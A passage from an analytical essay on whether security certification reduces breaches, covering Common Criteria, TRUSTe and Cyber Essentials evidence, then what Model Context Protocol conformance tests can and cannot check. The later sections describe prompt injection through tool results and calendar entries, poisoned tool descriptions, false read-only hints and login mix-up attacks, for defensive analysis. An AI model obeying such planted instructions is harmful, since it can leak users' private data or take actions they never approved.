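| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Control of product versions (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with a higher EAL did not have noticeably fewer known flaws, and the correlation of −0.02 could easily be chance. Their flaws were somewhat less severe on average, but the assurance level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking (0.28 squared). The severity result also rests on much less data, because only products with a known flaw have a severity to measure. The significance level the researchers report would fit a sample of about 190 products.

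Matyas and Svenda conclude that, for most of the requirements they examined, stricter requirements are associated with fewer and less severe flaws. That is accurate, but the link with the number of flaws is too weak to be of much use to a buyer. Even the link with severity may have little to do with the evaluation, because different kinds of product tend to have different assurance levels, and a flaw in an operating system may be more dangerous than one in a simpler device, whatever their levels.

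The number of known flaws also depends partly on how hard people have looked. Thousands of researchers study a popular operating system, while an obscure network device may have serious flaws that nobody has reported. Janovsky, the study's first author, presented preliminary results in a 2022 talk, *Do security certification schemes improve security?*, and described some of the numbers as "sketchy". In those results, better test coverage went with slightly more flaws, at a correlation of 0.14. The EAL had a correlation of −0.12 with the number of flaws and −0.15 with their severity, and both estimates had changed considerably by the final paper. The number of certificates with known flaws also fell, from 616 to 362, even though the collection had grown.

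Some of the matches may also be false alarms because about 41% of the flaws were public before the product was certified. Either the vendor had already patched the certified version or the evaluators had let a known flaw through, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the public documents. The researchers read 25 later updates to certified products that discussed flaws, and found that one vendor had taken three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when its product was certified. Another vendor left a vulnerable feature in its product and changed the instructions so that customers would keep it switched off.

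The study's greatest limitation is that it has no uncertified comparison group, so it can compare assurance levels but not certified products with uncertified ones. The researchers found similar kinds of flaw in certified products and open-source software, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. This does not show that the number of flaws was similar, because a certified product could have a tenth as many flaws as an uncertified one, in the same proportions.

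There is even less evidence of this kind for FIPS 140. In *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (2024), Janovsky said the team was failing to match modules to known flaws. The flaw database might list the right chip, for example, but with different firmware from the certified version.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the failure rates of certified and uncertified products. *SoK* (2026) sorts failures in Common Criteria evaluations into types, drawing on public documents and experience at an American evaluation laboratory. This may help evaluators avoid mistakes, but it does not include uncertified products.

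### Websites with a privacy seal

One study did have a large comparison group, and it found that certified sites did worse than uncertified ones. TRUSTe awarded websites a seal to show that they met its privacy standards. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School compared sites that had the seal with others on an internet provider's list of more than 500,000 popular sites. He judged them using SiteAdvisor, a McAfee service that warned people about sites with malicious content or links to spam.

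Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The study measures harmful behaviour by a site's owner, not security flaws or breaches. A site can be well protected against intruders and still send spam to everyone who gives it an e-mail address.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Honest sites with a good reputation gain little from a seal, but a site with something to hide gains a lot if visitors trust it. If the certifier checks little, the dishonest site can get one. The difference in demand doesn't have to be large. Out of 100,000 sites, suppose 2,500 are untrustworthy, and that 2.2% of these have the seal, compared with 1% of the trustworthy ones:

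```
Untrustworthy sites with the seal:  2.2% ×  2,500 =  55
Trustworthy sites with the seal:    1.0% × 97,500 = 975
Share of certified sites that are untrustworthy:
55 / (55 + 975) = 5.3%
```

This is close to what Edelman found, although the seal has not made any site worse and nearly 95% of certified sites are trustworthy.

Edelman's full paper is *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. The difference remained when he looked only at "complex" commercial sites, so the higher share of such sites among TRUSTe's customers does not fully explain it. He contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements. He disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the service whose ratings he relied on.

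TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had needed to change its policies, practices or website before certification. Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reports that TRUSTe also objected to the method and said that many of the worst offenders had since left its list.

Both sides could be right. TRUSTe's figures are evidence of scrutiny, and its reviews may have improved every site that applied. But if the applicants were bad enough beforehand, the certified sites could still be worse than average. If Edelman's list was out of date and the worst offenders had already left, the difference would be smaller, but TRUSTe had still certified those sites at some point.

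The TRUSTe result probably does not carry over directly to the three security regimes. A vendor that wants a FIPS certificate has to pay for laboratory tests and fix the problems they find, so the certificate is a poor investment for a fraudulent company. A PCI DSS self-assessment questionnaire is closer to the TRUSTe case because it costs little to complete and often nobody checks it.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

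The most encouraging comparison of firms comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It covers five basic controls:

- firewalls
- secure configuration
- control of user accounts
- protection against malware
- prompt security updates

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests.

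The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), cites 2022 insurance data in which organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which runs the scheme with the ministry, later gave a figure of 92%, which it got from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

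Insurance claims are a fairly close proxy for breaches, which makes these figures more relevant than a count of flaws. But an organisation may pay for a small incident itself, or forget that it has insurance if the cover came free with a certificate. The percentages also appear without the number of organisations or claims behind them. If only a handful of certified organisations claimed in a year, a few more claims could change the result considerably.

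Certified organisations also differ from uncertified ones. About 31% of large UK businesses had the certificate, compared with only 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff. Among the uncertified organisations that the evaluators surveyed, 72% used no other security scheme or standard. But 35% of the scheme's users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations did not seek certification because they were unusually careful, although being able to win government contracts may itself be a sign of good management.

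Epidemiologists studying smoking and lung cancer worked out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole difference in risk. The same calculation applies to selection here. An 80% reduction means that uncertified organisations claim five times as often as certified ones. For selection alone to explain this, some other characteristic, such as carelessness, must make an organisation at least five times as likely to claim and be at least five times as common among uncertified organisations. For the 92% figure, both numbers rise to 12.5.

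The careless firms in the earlier example don't meet this condition. They are six times as likely as careful firms to suffer a breach, but only 2.7 times as common among uncertified firms as among certified ones. That is enough to double the breach rate, but not to multiply it by five. A hidden difference large enough to explain the insurance figures seems unlikely, especially if the organisations all bought similar cover. If the underlying counts are sound, the controls probably prevent some claims, but the true effect could be much smaller than 80% or 92%, because selection and unreported incidents can each account for part of the difference.

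It is also unclear whether the certificate or the controls account for the 92%. The government's web page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, attributes the figure to organisations with "controls in place", although the insurer compared organisations with and without certification. An organisation could adopt the controls without applying for certification, and users told the evaluators that they would very likely have done so, though the evaluators suspected overconfidence. DSIT also cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. That study supports the choice of controls, but does not show how many certified organisations keep them working.

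The evaluation mostly measured attitudes. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to count successful attacks, because many organisations have never had one and others won't admit to it. Among the current or former holders, 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of cyber risks and 76% had taken further precautions, which is evidence of more scrutiny. But organisations without a certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence, so such answers are weak evidence of who is safer.

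NCSC also describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, after which incidents fell by about 80%. Because the request went to all the partners, the result is less affected by more careful firms choosing to certify. But if the company made the request after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. A comparison with similar firms that didn't have the requirement would show how much of the decline was due to certification.

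### A study that could separate selection from effect

The cleanest method is a randomized trial. Researchers could recruit 4,000 firms that are interested in certification but not yet certified, and give a random half of them a voucher that pays for it. Firms without a voucher could still buy a certificate. The two groups would start out equally careful on average, so a later difference in breaches would be due to the voucher or to chance.

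Not every firm would use its voucher, so the researchers should compare everyone who received one with everyone who did not. If they compared only the firms that went through with it, selection would come back in. Suppose the results after a year are:

| | Firms | Certified | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 2,000 | 1,200 | 150 |
| No voucher | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

The vouchers led to 1,000 additional certificates and 50 fewer breaches. If a voucher affects breaches only by getting firms certified, then certification prevented one breach for every 20 firms that got a certificate because of a voucher. A trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large. If breaches were much rarer, the trial would need many more firms or several years.

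The researchers would also have to count breaches in the same way for both groups. Certification may help a firm notice attacks it would otherwise have missed, so certified firms could report more breaches while suffering fewer. For card data, banks could trace fraudulent payments back to the shops where the victims used their cards, whether or not the shops had noticed a theft.

A third group could get the same money and advice to put the controls in place, but no assessment or certificate. Comparing this group with the voucher group would show whether the assessment adds anything beyond the controls.

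Without a trial, researchers could follow firms over time, as DSIT already does in its *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2025), whose fourth yearly round took place in 2024. Researchers could compare the change in incidents at firms that became certified with the change at similar firms that did not. This would remove the effect of constant differences between the firms, but not of other changes made at the same time as certification, such as when a new security manager orders both a certificate and better backups.

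Researchers could also use the card brands' rules to test whether formal assessment reduces breaches. A merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs a full report from an assessor, while one with fewer can usually assess itself. Merchants just above and just below the threshold are otherwise much alike and have to meet the same standard, so a difference in breaches between them would mostly reflect the assessment. Few merchants are that close to the threshold, however, so finding a difference would probably take many years of data.

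For products, a laboratory could keep both the version of each module that the vendor first submitted and the version that passed. Independent attackers would then spend equal time on each, without knowing which was which. Flaws found only in the first version would be ones the process had removed, and flaws found in both would be ones the laboratory had missed. To allow for what vendors would have fixed on their own, a randomly chosen second group of vendors could spend the same time and money on a security review of their choice before going to the laboratory, and the attackers could test those modules too.

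## What conformance tests for AI interfaces check today

Researchers have two decades or more of certificates from FIPS 140, Common Criteria and PCI DSS to study, but conformance tests for AI interfaces are much newer. The Model Context Protocol project made its tests available to developers on 23 January 2026 and scheduled the first official ratings for a month later. This record is too short to show how often products that pass turn out to be insecure. But the tests and the rules behind them are public, so anyone can work out what a pass covers.

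### One exchange, from request to result

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it needs other software to check a calendar or delete a file. MCP defines the messages that pass between an MCP client and an MCP server. The client is part of the user's application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own computer or on the internet.

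Suppose a user asks an assistant when the next high tide at Dover is. The client first asks a tide server which tools it offers. Leaving out some routine fields, the request is:

```
{ "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with a list, which in this case has one entry:

```
{ "tools": [ {
    "name": "next_high_tide",
    "description": "Gives the time of the next high tide at a port",
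    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "port": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["port"] } } ] }
```

The application shows this entry to the model. The model works out from the description that the tool fits the question, and from the schema that the tool needs the name of a port. The client then sends the call:

```
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "next_high_tide",
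              "arguments": { "port": "Dover" } } }
```

The server looks up the tide and returns the result:

```
{ "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "14:20" } ],
  "isError": false }
```

The application passes "14:20" to the model, which writes the answer. The model has now read the description and the result, both from whoever runs the tide server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, marks binding rules with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD. For example, a server MUST validate all inputs to its tools, while an application SHOULD let a person refuse a tool call.

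Most developers produce these messages with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol in a particular programming language. Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) reports that the leading SDKs are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. A mistake in one of them can therefore spread to many products.

The announcement accompanied the specification of 28 July 2026, which changed how clients and servers start communicating. Previously, a client had to open a session with a server and include the session ID in every later message. Now each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. Older clients and servers need new code to support this, so it was a good time to test whether the SDKs all implemented the new rules in the same way.

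### How the conformance suite works

The suite takes the place of whatever the product would normally connect to. Ecosyste.ms' *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, a copy of the project's documentation from January 2026, describes how the suite tests both clients and servers. To test a client, the suite starts a simulated server, runs the client against it and records the messages. To test a server, it connects as a client, sends requests and examines the replies.

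Each test is a scenario, such as listing the tools, calling one or logging in, and contains one or more checks that each pass or fail. In the tide example, a check might confirm that the server's reply contains a list and that every tool in it has a valid schema. If a product doesn't follow a recommendation, the suite reports a warning instead of a failure.

An SDK is a library, so its maintainers have to build something with it before the suite can test it. Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed that each SDK have an "everything server" with a prescribed set of simple tools, including one that returns a greeting and another that returns an image. The suite can then compare what the tools return with the expected results. It therefore tests the SDK through a small sample program rather than the products people build with it.

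Maintainers can list the scenarios that they expect to fail. Their automated builds then succeed if those scenarios, and no others, fail. This helps maintainers notice new mistakes while they work on old ones, but a successful build may hide many failures. For example, MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an August 2026 audit, the official PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Most of the failures concerned login. The maintainers had declared all the failures in advance, but the audit still counted them.

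### Scenarios that simulate attacks

Some scenarios simulate attacks as well as checking whether well-behaved programs understand each other. Paul Carleton, an Anthropic engineer who leads the testing work, announced that his conference talk in New York in April would explain how the suite improves security this way (Carleton 2026). *Conformance Coverage*, from the independent MCP implementation mcpkit, reproduces the project's list of requirements, including at least three checks for recent protocol changes that simulate attacks.

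The most elaborate test concerns logins. Many MCP servers rely on a separate authorization server, which checks who the user is and gives the client a short code. The client exchanges this code for a token that gives access to the user's account. A client that uses many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending them a code issued by a legitimate authorization server, which may give the attacker access to the user's account there.

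As a defence, the authorization server puts its name in the response. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that before redeeming the code, a client must compare any such name with the one it recorded at the start. The suite has six checks for these rules. One covers clients that normalize the two names before comparing them, which could make different names look the same. A test can detect failures because a client that is deceived sends the code to the wrong place, where the suite can record its arrival.

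Another check concerns servers that need to ask the user something halfway through a task. The server returns its question together with a string that records how far it had got, and the client sends this string back with the answer. Model Context Protocol's release-candidate post (2026) gives an example in which a server asks whether to delete three files. The string looks like gibberish but is only a standard encoding of this:

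```
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

A malicious client could replace the file names in the string before returning it, and a server that doesn't check for changes would then delete the wrong files. The suite returns an altered string, and the server passes if it rejects the string.

A third group of checks covers requests whose header and body don't match. Under the July specification, a request sent over the web repeats the tool's name in its header, so that a company's gateway can block forbidden tools without reading the whole message. An attacker could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body. Servers must refuse a request if the two names differ.

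These attacks are real, and resisting them makes a server or client safer. But the suite checks only the outcome of its own attempt. The specification also requires servers to protect the returned string properly, for instance with a cryptographic signature. According to mcpkit's list, the suite does not test this because it happens inside the server. A server could sign its strings with a key that anyone could look up, like the one FortiOS used for its random numbers, and still reject the suite's altered string.

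### What a tier promises

The project sorts SDKs into three tiers, which Harper and Weinberger proposed in October 2025. Their proposal has the number SEP-1730, where SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* gives the current requirements, of which these are the most important:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
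| Support for new protocol features | Before the new specification comes out | Within six months | No commitment |
| First assessment of a reported problem | Two business days | One month | No commitment |
| Repair of a critical bug | Seven days | Two weeks | No commitment |

A bug is critical if it stops the protocol's basic functions or is a vulnerability that scores at least 7.0 on the CVSS severity scale. Tier 1 is therefore partly a promise about maintenance. For someone choosing an SDK, the promise to fix critical bugs within a week may well matter more than the test result, because it also covers bugs that no test has found.

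The maintainers of each official SDK run the tests themselves, on their current code, and publish the results. To move up a tier, they assess their own SDK, submit the evidence and pass the tests on their latest stable release. The project's SDK Working Group decides and publishes its reasons. If a Tier 1 SDK fails any test continuously for four weeks, the group may move it down.

This is self-assessment, but an outside party makes the final decision. It is less worrying than a PCI questionnaire that nobody checks, because the test suite is public and anyone who doubts a result can run it on the same code. Anyone who claimed a false pass rate for an SDK would risk being caught quickly.

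The four Tier 1 SDKs at the July release were those for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. The Ruby SDK joined them later with a 100% pass rate, according to Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*. The PHP SDK is in Tier 3, partly because of its client tests.

A pass rate of 100% refers only to the tests that count. The project leaves out:

- tests that it has marked as pending or skipped
- tests whose correctness somebody has formally disputed, until the project settles the dispute
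- tests of experimental features
- tests of compatibility with older versions, unless the SDK claims it

No tier requires the optional extensions either, such as the one for long-running tasks. Most of these exclusions are reasonable. For example, it would be unfair to lower an SDK's tier because of a faulty test. But two SDKs with the same score may differ a lot in what they can do beyond the core protocol.

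The larger limitation is that a tier covers only the SDK, not the tools developers build with it. A developer can use a Tier 1 SDK to write a tool that pastes its input straight into a database command, the kind of flaw Heartland's intruders used to get in. The tests also do not check how maintainers protect their publishing credentials, which was the weak point at LiteLLM.

Harper and Weinberger suggested that SDKs could display their score as a badge, such as "90% MCP Compliant". A developer who knows the rules will understand the badge, but a customer who sees it on the website of a product built with the SDK might think it describes the product.

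### A test or a documented exclusion for every rule

A score of 100% means little if the tests cover only the easy rules, a problem the maintainers saw early. Before 2026, tests for a new feature came after the feature or not at all, and they sometimes showed that two SDKs had implemented the same sentence in the specification differently.

The Model Context Protocol project responded with another proposal, SEP-2484. Under it, a change to the protocol cannot become final until someone has written a conformance scenario for it and the scenario has passed on a working example. The change must also come with a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, each with either the check that covers it or a reason for leaving it out. Rules that only permit something need no entry.

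The sponsor, a maintainer who guides the proposal through the process, decides what counts as a requirement and confirms that the list is complete, but does not have to review the test code. If a test conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails.

The entries in mcpkit's copy of these lists, for twelve proposals, add up to 79 requirements with a check, 78 with a documented exclusion and two with neither. The split is less alarming than it looks. At least 18 of the exclusions concern rules that a later change replaced or moved into an optional extension. Many others are about matters with little bearing on security, such as how long a client should keep a list of tools before fetching it again. But some of the excluded rules matter a great deal:

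| Requirement | Reason for having no test |
|---|---|
| Clients must keep their long-lived login tokens confidential | Storage is internal to the client |
| Servers must treat a returned state string as if an attacker controlled it | Internal security posture |
| Implementations should limit how complex a tool's schema can be, so that it cannot tie up the processor | Internal limit |
| Developers should not put passwords or keys in headers that others can read | Advice to people |
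| Gateways must return an error when validation fails | The suite tests only clients and servers |

The project gives honest reasons for the gaps in its tests, and most of those reasons are right. For example, no exchange of messages can show whether a client keeps its tokens in an encrypted file or in plain text. The project also deserves credit for listing the gaps, because a FIPS certificate comes with no comparable list of what the laboratory could not examine.

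However, the exclusions do not lower any score. mcpkit's table shows the status "pass" for the caching proposal, which has seven checks and 13 exclusions. This status means that every requirement has either a check or a reason for its exclusion, not that a product meets all 20.

SEP-2484 also requires no security tests beyond what each proposal's own text requires, and it exempts proposals that only recommend ways to harden a product. It does not apply to older parts of the specification. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals dates SEP-2484 to 27 March 2026. The 2025 rules on logins and tool calls may have tests, but nobody had to account for every sentence in those rules.

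### Testing systems already in use

SDK maintainers test a sample program on a developer's machine, but customers are more interested in the server a company runs, which may use an old version of the SDK or add its own code. Anyone can already test a running server with the suite, which needs only the server's address. Carleton (2026) announced that he would introduce a hosted version for testing deployed clients and servers at a conference in Amsterdam in September. He describes the July specification as the first release to require conformance tests as part of the process for changing the protocol.

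One small audit suggests that old versions of the specification are common. In August 2026, the developer of mcpgantlet, a separate tool for checking MCP servers, audited five implementations by other people. None supported the July specification, and all five followed editions from March or June 2025. A test against the new rules would have reported about 40 violations, but 26 of those only reflected the difference between versions. Five products are too few to represent all MCP software, and the developer has an interest in showing that other tools raise false alarms. The figures still show why a test result should name the version of the specification, since a server that correctly follows an old edition is out of date, which is a different problem from breaking the rules.

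Customers could learn more from hosted tests than from an SDK's tier, because hosted tests examine the system they will use. But hosted tests will probably be less able to check whether answers are correct. The suite includes the expected output of its prescribed sample tools, but not of a company's own tide table or payroll system. For those, it can check the form of the reply and some general rules, such as the one about contradictory headers.

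### A rule that messages cannot reveal

A written security rule can be hard to turn into a test, and the protocol's rule on tool annotations is one example. A server may attach annotations to a tool as short hints about its behaviour, such as that it only reads data or that it may destroy something. Under the specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

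The rule makes sense because the server's developer writes the hints. Model Context Protocol's post on tool annotations (2026) points out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An application that skipped its confirmation dialog for every tool labeled read-only would allow the deletion without asking the user.

Suppose the suite's simulated server offers a tool called `tidy_folder` with the read-only hint, and the suite waits to see what the client does. It can observe whether the client calls the tool, when and with which arguments. It cannot see what happened on the user's screen:

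| What happens in the application | What the suite receives |
|---|---|
| It ignores the hint and asks the user, who agrees | A call to `tidy_folder` |
| It believes the hint and does not ask | A call to `tidy_folder` |
| It ignores the hint and asks the user, who refuses | Nothing |
| It believes the hint, but the model chooses another tool | Nothing |

The first and third applications obey the rule and the other two break it, but the messages do not separate them.

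A better test would need access to the application. The tester could set it up with a simulated user who refuses every request, mark the server as untrusted and run the same task many times, half with the read-only hint and half without. If the application called the tool only when the hint was there, the hint must have changed its decision, which would break the rule. This is possible in principle, but somebody would have to adapt the test to each application's dialogs and settings. The test also would not cover an SDK, which only passes the hints along.

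Some careless applications would pass even this test. An application that never asks the user about any tool obeys the rule because it ignores the hints. It disregards the recommendation to keep a person in the loop, but that recommendation is not binding. The maintainers report that many developers of autonomous agents find confirmation dialogs a nuisance and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. That can be a sound choice, but the messages also do not show whether the sandbox contains the agent.

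The word "trusted" is also a problem, because each client uses its own criteria for which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such a client could accept every hint from every server, and its developer could still claim that it follows the rule. The maintainers acknowledge this and advise developers to use hints for convenience and to rely on firmer controls, such as network restrictions, for anything that must be guaranteed.

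Besides annotations, a server's developer can write a description of each tool, which is free text that goes straight to the model. Kanellopoulos argues in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that this makes the description an unresolved way to attack MCP. He quotes an admission in the November 2025 specification that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

### Malformed messages and hostile ones

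Conformance tests work best for checking how a server handles invalid messages. If a client asks the tide server for a tool called `next_low_tide`, which does not exist, the server should return an error with the code −32602. The suite can send such a request and check the code. Every competent tester will get the same result, and a developer whose server fails will know what to fix.

This kind of test also helps security. Programs often go wrong when they receive unexpected input, so a server that rejects malformed requests gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit it.

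If the tide server returns the right time followed by an instruction for the model to do something the user never asked for, the reply is still valid. It contains a list with one item of type "text", and the text is a string of characters, just as in an answer without the instruction.

This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. It works because models follow instructions in text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those planted by someone else in a web page or e-mail. The server's operator need not be involved, because a mail server working as intended will still deliver a malicious message.

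The harm an injection can do depends on which tools the model can use. The maintainers cite the software developer Simon Willison, who calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of sending information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that uses a calendar entry, an MCP server that reads calendars and a tool that runs programs on the user's computer. A test of the calendar server alone would find nothing wrong, because the danger arises only when a user combines it with the other tool, which MCP makes easy to do.

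The specification partly addresses the problem. Servers must sanitize the output of their tools, and clients should validate results before passing them to the model. These rules are clear enough for a control character that could disrupt a program, but much less clear for ordinary language. For example, "Please send me the report by Friday" is an instruction, but a mail server that removed every such sentence would be useless.

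A tester could still plant a harmless instruction and see whether the assistant follows it, but the result would be a rate rather than a pass or fail. An assistant that obeyed planted instructions 2% of the time would get through a 20-attempt test without a failure about two times in three. The rate would also apply only to a particular model in a particular application, so it could change when either did, and it couldn't be measured for an SDK alone, which contains no model.

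One partial defence would be easier to test. An application could record that untrusted content has entered a session and from then on ask for approval before any data leaves the computer. It would need to know which tools read outside material and which can send data. By March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, and several would supply that kind of information. But the information would again be only a hint, and its value would depend on who wrote it.

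### Which flaws break the specification

When somebody finds a vulnerability in an MCP product, it is useful to ask separately whether the flaw breaks a rule and whether a test could have shown it. The answers do not always go together:

| Flaw | Does it break a binding rule? | Could messages reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A server accepts an altered state string | Yes | Yes, and the suite has a check |
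| A tool pastes its input into a database command | Yes, since servers must validate inputs | Only if the tester attacks that particular tool |
| A client stores its login tokens without protection | Yes | No |
| An application runs every tool without asking the user | No, it ignores a recommendation | No |
| A tool with a read-only hint deletes files | No rule guarantees that a hint is true | Only if the tester can inspect the files afterwards |
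| A model obeys an instruction in a calendar entry | Not necessarily | Not from the form of the messages |

A better test suite would help with the second flaw. Testers could send every tool on a server inputs that commonly cause trouble. PCI scanners do this with web forms, although they missed both SQL injection flaws in the BuggyCart experiment. For the third flaw, someone would have to inspect the client's code or files.

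The last three need a different remedy, because a product can have them and still conform. The project could make some recommendations binding, but requiring a person's approval for every tool call would prevent much of what people want autonomous agents to do. The project could not sensibly require that a model never be deceived, since no developer knows how to build such a model.

### Tests between real products

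A simulated partner behaves as the suite's developers expect. Real products can behave differently, so two of them can pass every check and still fail to work together. A community group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, plans to test how well real products work together using MCP. The group's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) invites makers of clients, servers and gateways to connect their products and show the results at an identity management conference.

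The participants will test MCP's authorization features and its extensions for large organisations, at the scale companies would use them. This fills a gap in the tiers, which do not require extensions. The setup is also closer to what a company would install, with a gateway in the middle that the conformance suite does not examine. However, all the participants want the connection to succeed. The test can show that an employee with the right permissions gets in, but it will show less about whether an intruder would be kept out unless a participant agrees to act as one.

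## Whether AI interface conformance would repeat the gap

An assistant could pass every conformance test for its MCP client and still leak its user's mail. In the three older regimes, certificates did most harm when people relied on them for something they did not cover, so a pass with well-understood limits would not repeat that history. The argument that AI interfaces will repeat it has five premises:

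1. The written requirements are narrower than what users want.
2. The tests sample only some of the product's behaviour.
3. Buyers or regulators read the mark as a claim about security.
4. The system changes after the test.
5. Developers test themselves or choose the assessor.

The harm comes from buyers misreading the conformance mark. Buyers who know how little a pass covers can take other precautions, whatever else is wrong with the tests. But for buyers who think a pass covers more than it does, any one of the other weaknesses is enough to leave some of them with an insecure product they believe is safe.

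### Requirements narrower than what users want

FIPS 140 let vendors use a fixed key in the X9.31 generator because no requirement ruled it out. Similarly, the MCP specification doesn't require a model to ignore an instruction hidden in a calendar entry. People who connect an assistant to their mail want the mail to stay private, no matter who writes to them. The specification covers part of what that takes, such as secure logins, and leaves much of the rest to the application. The first premise therefore holds for AI interfaces.

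A defender could reply that an interface standard ought to be narrow. A standard for electrical plugs fixes the size and spacing of the pins, and people don't blame it for faults in the appliance. Narrow rules can also have precise tests. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how American authorities eventually came to prefer such tests for operating systems. In 2014 the US Common Criteria scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it limited itself to tightly specified tests of particular features.

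The National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) reports that participants disagreed about how much a certificate should cover. Some wanted it to cover one or two narrow attributes, while others wanted it to cover all realistic requirements together, because requirements often interfere with one another. Participants also warned that a standard with untestable criteria is unlikely to work, and that measuring "trivia" gives a false sense of security.

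The plug comparison works for a developer choosing an SDK but less well for the user of an assistant, because text from strangers reaches the model through the interface.

The MCP project, or somebody else, could offer a second mark for complete assistants, with a claim modelled on a Common Criteria security target:

- **Attacker:** anyone who can send the user an e-mail
- **Connected tools:** one named mail server, one calendar and one web browser
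- **Protected data:** all mail in the user's account
- **Claim:** no mail leaves the account unless the user has approved the recipient

Testers could try to disprove this claim, and buyers could compare it with their own situation. But it would apply only to one assistant with one model and one set of tools, so assessors would have to examine many products instead of a short list of SDKs.

Demanding requirements may also attract few vendors or customers. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria, had seven classes, from D, the lowest, to A1. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at class B2 or above, which Lipner attributes largely to a lack of customers. Digital Equipment cancelled one high-security evaluation that year because the market was too small, and IBM gave its B2 system to a consulting company.

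Another remedy would be to let assessors object to anything that looks dangerous, even if no rule forbids it. A FIPS tester with that freedom might have rejected a hard-coded key. Orange Book evaluators had some of this freedom, and vendors resented it. One former vendor employee told Lipner that the evaluators "made up" interpretations when a product did not match their idea of how it should work. Evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents for ordinary commercial systems. Vendors hired people to write these documents, but the vendors' own developers did not use them.

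### What 300 clean trials prove

Evaluators missed EUCLEAK for years because none of them had made Roche's attack work. Every test leaves out some behaviour, but how much this matters depends on the test's purpose. A server that returns the right error for an unknown tool today will almost certainly do so tomorrow, so one trial is nearly enough. The second premise is therefore fairly weak for simple protocol rules.

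It is much stronger for the behaviour of a model, which may obey a hidden instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next. Suppose a tester takes 300 e-mails at random from a large collection, all with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys none of them. If p is the share of such e-mails that the assistant would obey, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰:

```
p = 0.1%:   0.999^300 = 74%
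p = 0.5%:   0.995^300 = 22%
p = 1%:     0.99^300  =  4.9%
p = 2%:     0.98^300  =  0.2%
```

An assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. If an assistant passes, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n.

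A 1% limit on the attack success rate gives little protection against repeated attacks. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker with 200 independent tries has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Attacker's tries | Chance of success if the rate is 1% | Chance of success if the rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

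An attacker can send 200 e-mails for almost no money, either one to each of 200 users or 200 different wordings to one person. The tries may not be fully independent, because a message that fails against a model once may well fail again, but varying the wording reduces this problem.

Testers could run more trials, but they would need about 11,700 without a failure to show with the same confidence that an attacker with 200 tries has at most a 5% chance of success. At a dollar per trial, testing each version of each assistant would cost $11,700, which is easily affordable for a large company but not for a volunteer project.

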